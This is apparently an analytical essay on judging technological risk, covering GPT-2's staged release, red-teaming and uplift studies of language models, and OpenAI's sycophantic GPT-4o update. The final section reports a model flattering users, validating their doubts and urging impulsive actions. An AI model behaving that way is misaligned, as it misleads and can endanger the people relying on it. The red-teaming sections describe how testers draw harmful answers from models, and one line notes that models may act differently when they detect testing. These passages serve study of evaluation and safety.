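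Asilomar's omission of military uses looks more serious in retrospect. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it built a secret weapons programme in which scientists used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This closely resembled the first type of experiment in the 1974 letter, except that the scientists did it deliberately. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a secret state programme, but a group that considers only accidents can estimate their likelihood correctly and still miss the most dangerous use of its technology.

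### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI worried mainly about deliberate misuse when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses of GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published only the smallest version of the model. It called this an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

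The company had set no date for releasing the rest. In May it adopted a plan it called a "staged release", as MIT Technology Review reported. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. The sizes are numbers of *parameters*, the values a model adjusts as it learns. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text.

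| 2019 | Version released | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI's own samples and judgement |
| May | 355 million | Online talk of misuse had declined, and other groups could already build similar models |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and others had released larger models |

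### What OpenAI looked for between the steps

OpenAI staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They divided potential attackers into three groups: curious or ideological people with little skill, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those working for governments. People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but few had explicit plans and most seemed to understand little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues saw no sign that anyone was acting on this talk, and suspected that press coverage of OpenAI's warning had started much of it.

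This evidence covers amateurs much better than professionals, who do not discuss their plans on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged the gap and said it could not devote significant resources to tracking government-backed groups.

Monitoring for misuse could also miss the activity of a single student. In October 2019 Max Weiss, an undergraduate at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of all the comments. Weiss was testing the system and had the comments withdrawn. On 5 November OpenAI reported that it had seen no instances of misuse.

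Four outside institutions also studied the model. Researchers at one of them, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and each copy could then produce propaganda for its ideology. Developers would now call this red-teaming. It showed that the misuse was possible but did not establish that anyone would attempt it.

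At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found news stories generated by each version of GPT-2. Stories from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, those from the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That is a sensible way to judge one step, but a developer can approve a series of versions, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without ever asking whether the total increase is acceptable.

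OpenAI also built a detector that could recognise the full model's writing about 95% of the time. If people wrote a million posts on a website and GPT-2 wrote 10,000, a detector that was right about 95% of each group would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts, but it would also wrongly flag 50,000 posts written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector needed to be at least 99.9% accurate, which would reduce the false flags to 1,000. The staged release gave researchers time to work on a defence, but the defence was not ready when OpenAI released the full model.

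### The charge of exaggeration

Many researchers thought OpenAI was overreacting or seeking publicity. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language had mostly reacted negatively. They said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

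In reply, OpenAI conceded in November that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". But it also said the release had been a test case for later, more powerful models. It had continued with the remaining steps even after others released larger models, to complete the test.

The concession supports the critics on how urgent the danger was. Their charge about motives is harder to settle, since a company can be worried and also enjoy the publicity. The argument about practice seems reasonable, although the test is weak when a developer chooses its own testers and judges its own results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

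### What happened to the predicted misuse

By 2026 people were using much more capable models for most of the misuses OpenAI had described. On 8 October, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two propaganda campaigns.

The first campaign was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake research centre under an invented director, "Mia Clark", and hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also spread fake audio recordings. In one, an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

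In the second campaign, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

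OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few had scored above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Between them, the two campaigns included misleading articles, impersonation and mass-produced posts, three of the four misuses OpenAI had feared in 2019. The posts mattered least, although large-scale automation had been central to OpenAI's original worry.

It is less clear how much difference AI made. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses, and AI produced only a minority of their material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. But Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier the Iranians would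 have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept.

A Russian-linked propaganda site that began using AI provides better evidence about productivity. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and that readers rated them about as persuasive as its earlier ones. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion.

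OpenAI could see much more of how people used its models in 2026 than in 2019. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately, whereas ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, where staff can investigate suspicious accounts. Propagandists who use a downloaded model are still hard to observe, so the two campaigns are weak evidence of how common this misuse is.

### False, prevented or early?

A predicted harm may fail to appear because it was never going to happen, because the precautions stopped it, or because it needed more time. If the precautions stopped it, the harm should appear in places that lack them, or soon after they end. If it needed more time, it should appear as the technology improves or spreads. If it was never going to happen, it should not appear under any of these conditions.

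By this standard, the fear about ordinary experiments with E. coli K-12 was probably a false alarm. The NIH removed most of the precautions, the number of experiments grew enormously, and no outbreak followed. We can't conclude the same about experiments with toxins and dangerous microbes, because laboratories still contain those strictly, and their safety record could reflect good containment, low risk or both. The 1974 letter covered a wide range of experiments, so a single verdict on it would hide this difference.

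The staged release of GPT-2 probably prevented little harm. Anyone could download the full model after November 2019, and no major propaganda campaign is known to have used it. OpenAI had warned about both GPT-2 and language models in general. The first warning was close to a false alarm, and the second was early. A prediction that somebody will misuse a technology almost always comes true eventually if it gives no date or scale. OpenAI's warnings would have been easier to judge if it had said how capable a model would have to be before propagandists found it useful, and roughly when it expected such a model.

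### Counting false alarms

Cases like these make it hard to say how common false alarms are. In the best-known attempt to count them, the European Environment Agency's 2013 review, Hansen and Tickner accepted only 4 of 88 alleged false alarms as real. They judged each by looking first at international scientific reviews, then at national ones, and at individual studies only if neither existed.

Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than this method allows. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation. The review therefore measures how many of the critics' accusations were correct. Estimating how many precautions were unnecessary would require checking a representative sample of precautions. The four cases also can't be compared directly with the many ignored warnings elsewhere in the agency's volumes, because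 the editors specifically chose cases in which warnings had been ignored.

The review counts only alarms on which a regulator acted, so it also leaves out some harmful mistakes. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies later found no link, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. GPT-2 would not qualify either, since OpenAI acted without a regulator. The NIH's rules for the bacterium E. coli K-12 come closer to qualifying.

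Acting on an alarm can be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. As far as American officials knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. They decided to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of $135 million. The programme had reached 40 million people by the time it ended, but the epidemic never came.

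One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials rejected the idea because distribution had been too slow in the 1957 pandemic, when only about a quarter of the doses reached people before the massive outbreaks began. Storing the vaccine would have been much easier to reverse than injecting it, but people would have died waiting for their doses if the epidemic had come.

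## Red-teaming language models and what shapes its findings

Leading AI developers now routinely red-team their models before release, much as outside researchers did with GPT-2 in 2019. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, American planners had a red team play the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

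When a red team finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on who looked, for how long, and what the organisers asked them to look for.

### The steps of an exercise

Suppose a company has built a meal-planning assistant on a language model and worries that it might give dangerous advice. A red-teaming exercise would go roughly like this:

1. The company sets the scope. It might include advice that could poison someone or trigger an allergic reaction, and leave out dull recipes. It also decides whether to test the model alone or the finished product with its filters and search tools.
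2. It chooses the testers. A dietitian knows which foods are dangerous with which medicines, a security specialist knows how people get around safeguards, and the parent of a child with a nut allergy knows what a worried parent would ask.
3. It writes the instructions, with the goal, the time available and anything the testers must not do. It may also define harm or give examples.
4. The testers try to get harmful advice from the assistant. They record every attempt, including those that fail, because ten harmful answers in twenty attempts mean something different from ten in a million.
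5. Someone judges the answers. The judge may be an expert, the tester or another language model, and judges can disagree about, say, whether a very strict diet is harmful.
6. The developers group the failures by cause, start with the most serious, and retrain the model or add a filter.
7. The testers repeat the attempts that worked and make new ones, since the repair may block only the wording they used before. They also ask ordinary questions, in case the assistant now refuses to discuss peanuts at all.

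The testers can be experts, members of the public or programs. Experts can best judge whether a technical answer would work, but they are few and expensive, and colleagues tend to share assumptions. Public exercises bring in hundreds or thousands of people with different languages and habits, though many of them find nothing. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes the attacks and often another judges the answers. A company can repeat this cheaply after every change to its product. But a mistake by the judging model can distort thousands of results, and somebody still has to tell the attacking model what to look for.

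### How the instructions change the result

The wording of those instructions matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system they attack, the rules of conduct, the division of roles, the method of judging, the format for reports, the limits on time or attempts, whether everyone works at the same time, and the rewards.

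One set of red-teaming instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Some exercises lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Two companies could therefore do very different things and both report that they had red-teamed a model for the same harm.

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had given to human testers. These came from the AI companies Anthropic and Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set at three levels of detail for each of three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, which means loss of control over one's own decisions or identity. For physical harm, the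 least detailed version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the most detailed added one specific way of causing it.

The researchers combined five templates, three harms and three levels of detail to make 45 sets of instructions. The same small model wrote 100 attempts from each set and tried them on five models that anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success for the attacker. After technical failures, 20,812 answers remained to analyse.

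| Property of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The effect of more detailed instructions differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. This is probably because developers train models hardest to refuse specific, obviously dangerous requests. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five downloadable models, attempts at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and 5.3% with the most specific. A company that tests only for a narrowly defined danger may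 therefore be testing its product where its defences are strongest.

Feffer and colleagues guess that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones give it more material, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition narrows what it tries or leads it to refuse the task.

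The results for examples and definitions are weaker than 20,812 answers would suggest. The rewriting left each template's examples and definitions in place, so these comparisons are between five templates that also differ in many other ways. Another thousand attempts per template would not fix that. The researchers controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail, and they measured length afterwards.

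These effects are moderate. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model being attacked. The four properties in the table together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Still, the gap between 14% and 22% is large enough to reverse a comparison between two models if each developer writes its own instructions.

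The experiment with AI testers gives good reason to expect that the wording of instructions affects human testers too, but it can't show which wording works best for them. Using AI testers makes it possible to isolate the effect of wording, which is hard to do with people because they get tired, learn as they go and talk to each other. The instructions were originally for people, and the main patterns reappeared when a leading commercial model wrote the attempts, so they are not limited to one small attacker model. But some of the causes may not apply to people. A definition of harm might make an AI attacker refuse to continue, while a paid human tester might find it useful, and a volunteer might not read long instructions that help a model. Feffer and colleagues say that such simulations do not replace studies of people.

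They recommend that testers publish their instructions with their results, or at least describe the instructions under the thirteen headings if the full text could help an attacker. This would take almost no effort and would let readers see which harms nobody had looked for.

### Who is looking

Testers' backgrounds also affect the results. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use collections of red-teaming prompts, and concluded that practitioners often overlooked the setting, the type of conversation and the particular user. Someone testing the meal planner might mark advice on fasting as safe without considering a user with an eating disorder, or check only single answers when the danger builds up over a long conversation.

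Public red-teaming is partly an attempt to fix this. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that a developer's own testers are often too similar to one another and rely on the company's categories of harm rather than those its users would recognise. They describe three exercises from late 2024, all of which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to organise:

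- With the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it ran an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers.
- At a security conference that October, testers chosen from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software from four developers. They also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.
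- With Singapore's media regulator, it ran an exercise on cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

The Singapore exercise most clearly shows what a developer's own team might miss. An English-speaking tester in California may not recognise an insulting stereotype in Thai, however long the testing lasts. Kennedy and colleagues say the Singapore exercise produced data for new tests and identified areas for further work. But they describe how the exercises were designed rather than individual failures, and they do not compare the results with those of in-house teams. Their account therefore supports the idea that varied testers can recognise more kinds of harm, but it does not show how many failures the developers had missed. The American tasks were mild, which suited volunteers but limited what anyone could learn about severe harms.

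Prize competitions attract more persistent attackers. In the November 2026 challenge on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models in twelve days. Of these attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 24 ranked models, at rates from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26%, succeeded even once. If a company had picked three participants at random, there would have been a 40% chance that none of them succeeded. Professional testers should do better, but a small team can easily find no failures in a model that a larger group would break. The 2.8% is also a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use, which developers have to estimate by other methods.

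The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says that red teams can adapt to a particular system and look for its worst behaviour, which a fixed set of test questions cannot do. But it warns that finding no problem does not mean the risk is low, especially if the testers had little time or access. It also notes doubts about whether a second team would get the same results. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

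### From a harmful answer to added danger

Even a successful attack may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. Suppose a tester gets a model to explain how to commit a crime. The explanation might be wrong or available in any public library, or a criminal might lack the skill to follow it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-teaming for usually stopping once a harmful answer appears, without comparing it to what people could do with ordinary tools. Red-teaming can also miss a real danger, since a model might make somebody more dangerous by teaching basic skills without giving a single answer that a judge would mark as harmful.

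An *uplift study* measures this difference directly. As in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The group without AI needs realistic alternatives. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, this group could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and existing forum posts, while firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.

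Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone as well, to see whether people add anything to its work. They express the result as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

*U* = *H*(with AI) / *H*(without AI)

If 10% of people complete the task without AI and 30% with it, *U* is 3. The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a ratio of 2, even though ten times as many additional people succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made a new capability possible, but in a small study an infinite ratio could easily arise by chance. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a group of 20 would have no successes 36% of the time. Researchers should report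 the percentages alongside the ratio.

Researchers can't ask participants to commit real crimes, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. A person who succeeds at the substitute task may fail at the real one, or the reverse.

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial on cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people three multi-step security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading AI models. Most differences in completion rates between the two groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. It helped novices most with the first questions, which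 suggests that it helped them start more than it helped them finish.

Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges with or without AI, so those challenges reveal little about how much AI helps. The models' safeguards also affected the result, since half the people with AI had at least one request refused. The trial therefore measured help from models with safeguards in place, and an equally capable model without them might help more.

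A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that a model is safe. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. The whole sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (four people) and 6.6% of those without it (five people). Numbers this small are compatible with AI either doubling or halving the success rate. To support a claim of safety, researchers would need to decide in advance how much uplift is tolerable, then show that the plausible range of uplift lies below that limit.

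METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the result still surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. But a later analysis of the participants' conversations gives reason for caution. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice on steps that required no manual skill. The 2026 models no longer made those mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) had already found a large effect on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

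Uplift studies measure something more useful than red-teaming does, but they take too long to run for every release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. Developers launched four leading models while it was running, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests. This assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

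### Is red-teaming for show?

Some critics think that much red-teaming protects a company's reputation more than its users. Majumdar and colleagues argue that military red teams questioned a whole plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly look for flaws in a model they have already built, without asking whether the product is a good idea or how it will work with other software and real users. They write that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the company tracks the problems, fixes them and checks the fixes. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has done this, because many system cards give only a short summary.

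Defenders reply that red teams find failures nobody had listed. NIST drew this lesson from a competition it analysed with Gray Swan. Models increasingly withstand the attacks in standard tests, but a competition shows what determined people can still do. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test built from old attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

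As defenders of red-teaming argue, people who can adapt find things that a fixed test misses. This argument applies best to open-ended exercises. An exercise that gives testers a short list of harms and an hour to work through it is much like a fixed test. Developers need both open-ended exercises and fixed tests, because what testers discover in one exercise becomes part of later tests. Gray Swan, for example, reuses attacks from its competitions in this way.

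The critics' point about repairs is harder to answer, because finding a failure does not protect anyone unless someone fixes it. Boeing went ahead despite its test pilot's slow response in the simulator. An AI company can likewise ignore its red team and still truthfully report in its system card that the testing took place.

The charge therefore fairly describes some exercises, but it is not an objection to the method. An exercise deserves more trust if the company publishes the instructions and the number of attempts, says what it changed, and has people who didn't make the changes test the result. It also matters whether anyone involved had the authority to delay the release.

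## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it praised them too much. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. The update had done well on OpenAI's measurements, but some employees who tried it by hand had thought something was off.

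OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, gives the timeline. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

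### How several good changes made a flatterer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of a model accepting that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user wrote it. The April update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Such responses are more dangerous than a silly compliment if the user is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

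OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

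Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As an invented example, suppose the old scoring rated an honest answer about a bad business plan 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes gave the flattering answer 4 more points. With only one change, the honest answer still scores 6 points higher, so a team testing each change separately sees nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher, and further training on these scores makes the model flatter more.

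OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports a firmer internal conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

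The thumbs data had a weakness, because users were rating answers to their own prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, someone who has just described their business plan is a poor judge of whether praise for it is honest.

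### What each check measured

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test sets | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions | Experienced employees' sense of how the model behaved | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to launch |
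| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage | Users liked it |

The safety tests mostly checked whether attackers could misuse the model, but flattery endangers ordinary users who believe what the model tells them. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. Random assignment gives good evidence that the new version caused any difference between the groups. But the company learns only about the outcomes it records, and OpenAI recorded whether users approved of the responses. If researchers had tested thalidomide only by asking patients whether they liked it, the drug would have done well, because it was a good sedative.

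Suppose that 100 users of the old version and 100 users of the new one ask about a dangerous plan. The old version endorses 5 of the plans and the new one endorses 50. If the extra 45 people press thumbs-up, the company counts 45 harmful answers as successes. A larger test would measure users' approval more precisely, but it would still count harmful answers as successes. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so the same ratings could not be an independent check on that training.

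According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI gave a handful of candidate versions to some users, who preferred the answers of one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Later research partly explains why users might prefer such a version. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 participants that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

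People seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no demand among participants for a model more sycophantic than the standard one, and they liked GPT-5.2 slightly better than the older GPT-4o. According to the study, companies may already have set flattery near the level users prefer. That level can still be too high for someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

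### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on tests, where some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern stayed in the channel and never reached the formal test results.

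OpenAI then considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to consider, and points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down.

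Lambert's point has some force. If testers say that every second update feels off, the remark is weak evidence, and OpenAI has not said how often they say it. But waiting a few days to measure what was bothering the testers would have been better than either launching or abandoning the update.

Tests for sycophancy already existed. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Perez and colleagues had found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, a tester asks a factual question, objects to the answer with increasingly forceful arguments, and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. In the other, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which side of a political or philosophical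 argument the model supports. OpenAI could have run both tests on the old and new versions and compared the results.

These tests might have understated the problem, because a model that doesn't give in to users on arithmetic can still overpraise every poem they show it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) also finds that researchers seldom ask people whether they find the answers sycophantic. But the testers could have written a few hundred prompts about bad ideas and mediocre poems themselves.

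### A miss and an unheeded warning

The flattery itself was mostly a case of OpenAI failing to heed a warning. The people whose job was to judge the model's tone disliked the trait that turned out to be the problem, although the warning that reached the decision-makers may have been vague. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company knew about the hazard but overlooked the need to test for it before release.

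The effect on vulnerable people is harder to classify. In March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had received warnings about this kind of harm, but its investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign propaganda, and not yet for psychological distress, so the company did not know how many people were affected.

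The employees spoke to the Times after the backlash and the first lawsuits, so hindsight may have sharpened some of their accounts. The Slack messages would be better evidence of how clearly anyone had stated the warning before the launch.

### The version that came back

OpenAI quickly rolled back the update, but the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

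The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not measure the harm done by HH, which was in general use for only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update.

By August, removing GPT-4o had become difficult, as Collingridge would have expected. When OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5, many users complained that they had lost a companion. The company promptly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). It retired the model in February 2026 despite petitions, Tokenfeed reports.

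### What the lawsuits allege

The Associated Press reported that lawyers for seven ChatGPT users filed suits in California in November 2025, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the Raine case is due to go before a jury.

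Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their complaints, summarised in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), accuse the company of rushing out one model after another with too little safety testing. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

These are all allegations, and no court is known to have made a finding about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. The claim about motive is especially uncertain. Lambert thinks the April update was a training and testing error, and says that the people who shape models' behaviour at the leading companies do not think about engagement. But by April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for ChatGPT's managers. If the company chooses between versions partly by how often people come back, flattery can spread without anyone intending it.

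### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its account of 2 May OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release, and improve its other test sets and A/B tests;
- treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model first;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

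OpenAI published the sycophancy tests in August, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the GPT-5 model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of scorer judged the tests, part of the improvement may reflect that scorer's biases rather than a real drop in sycophancy.

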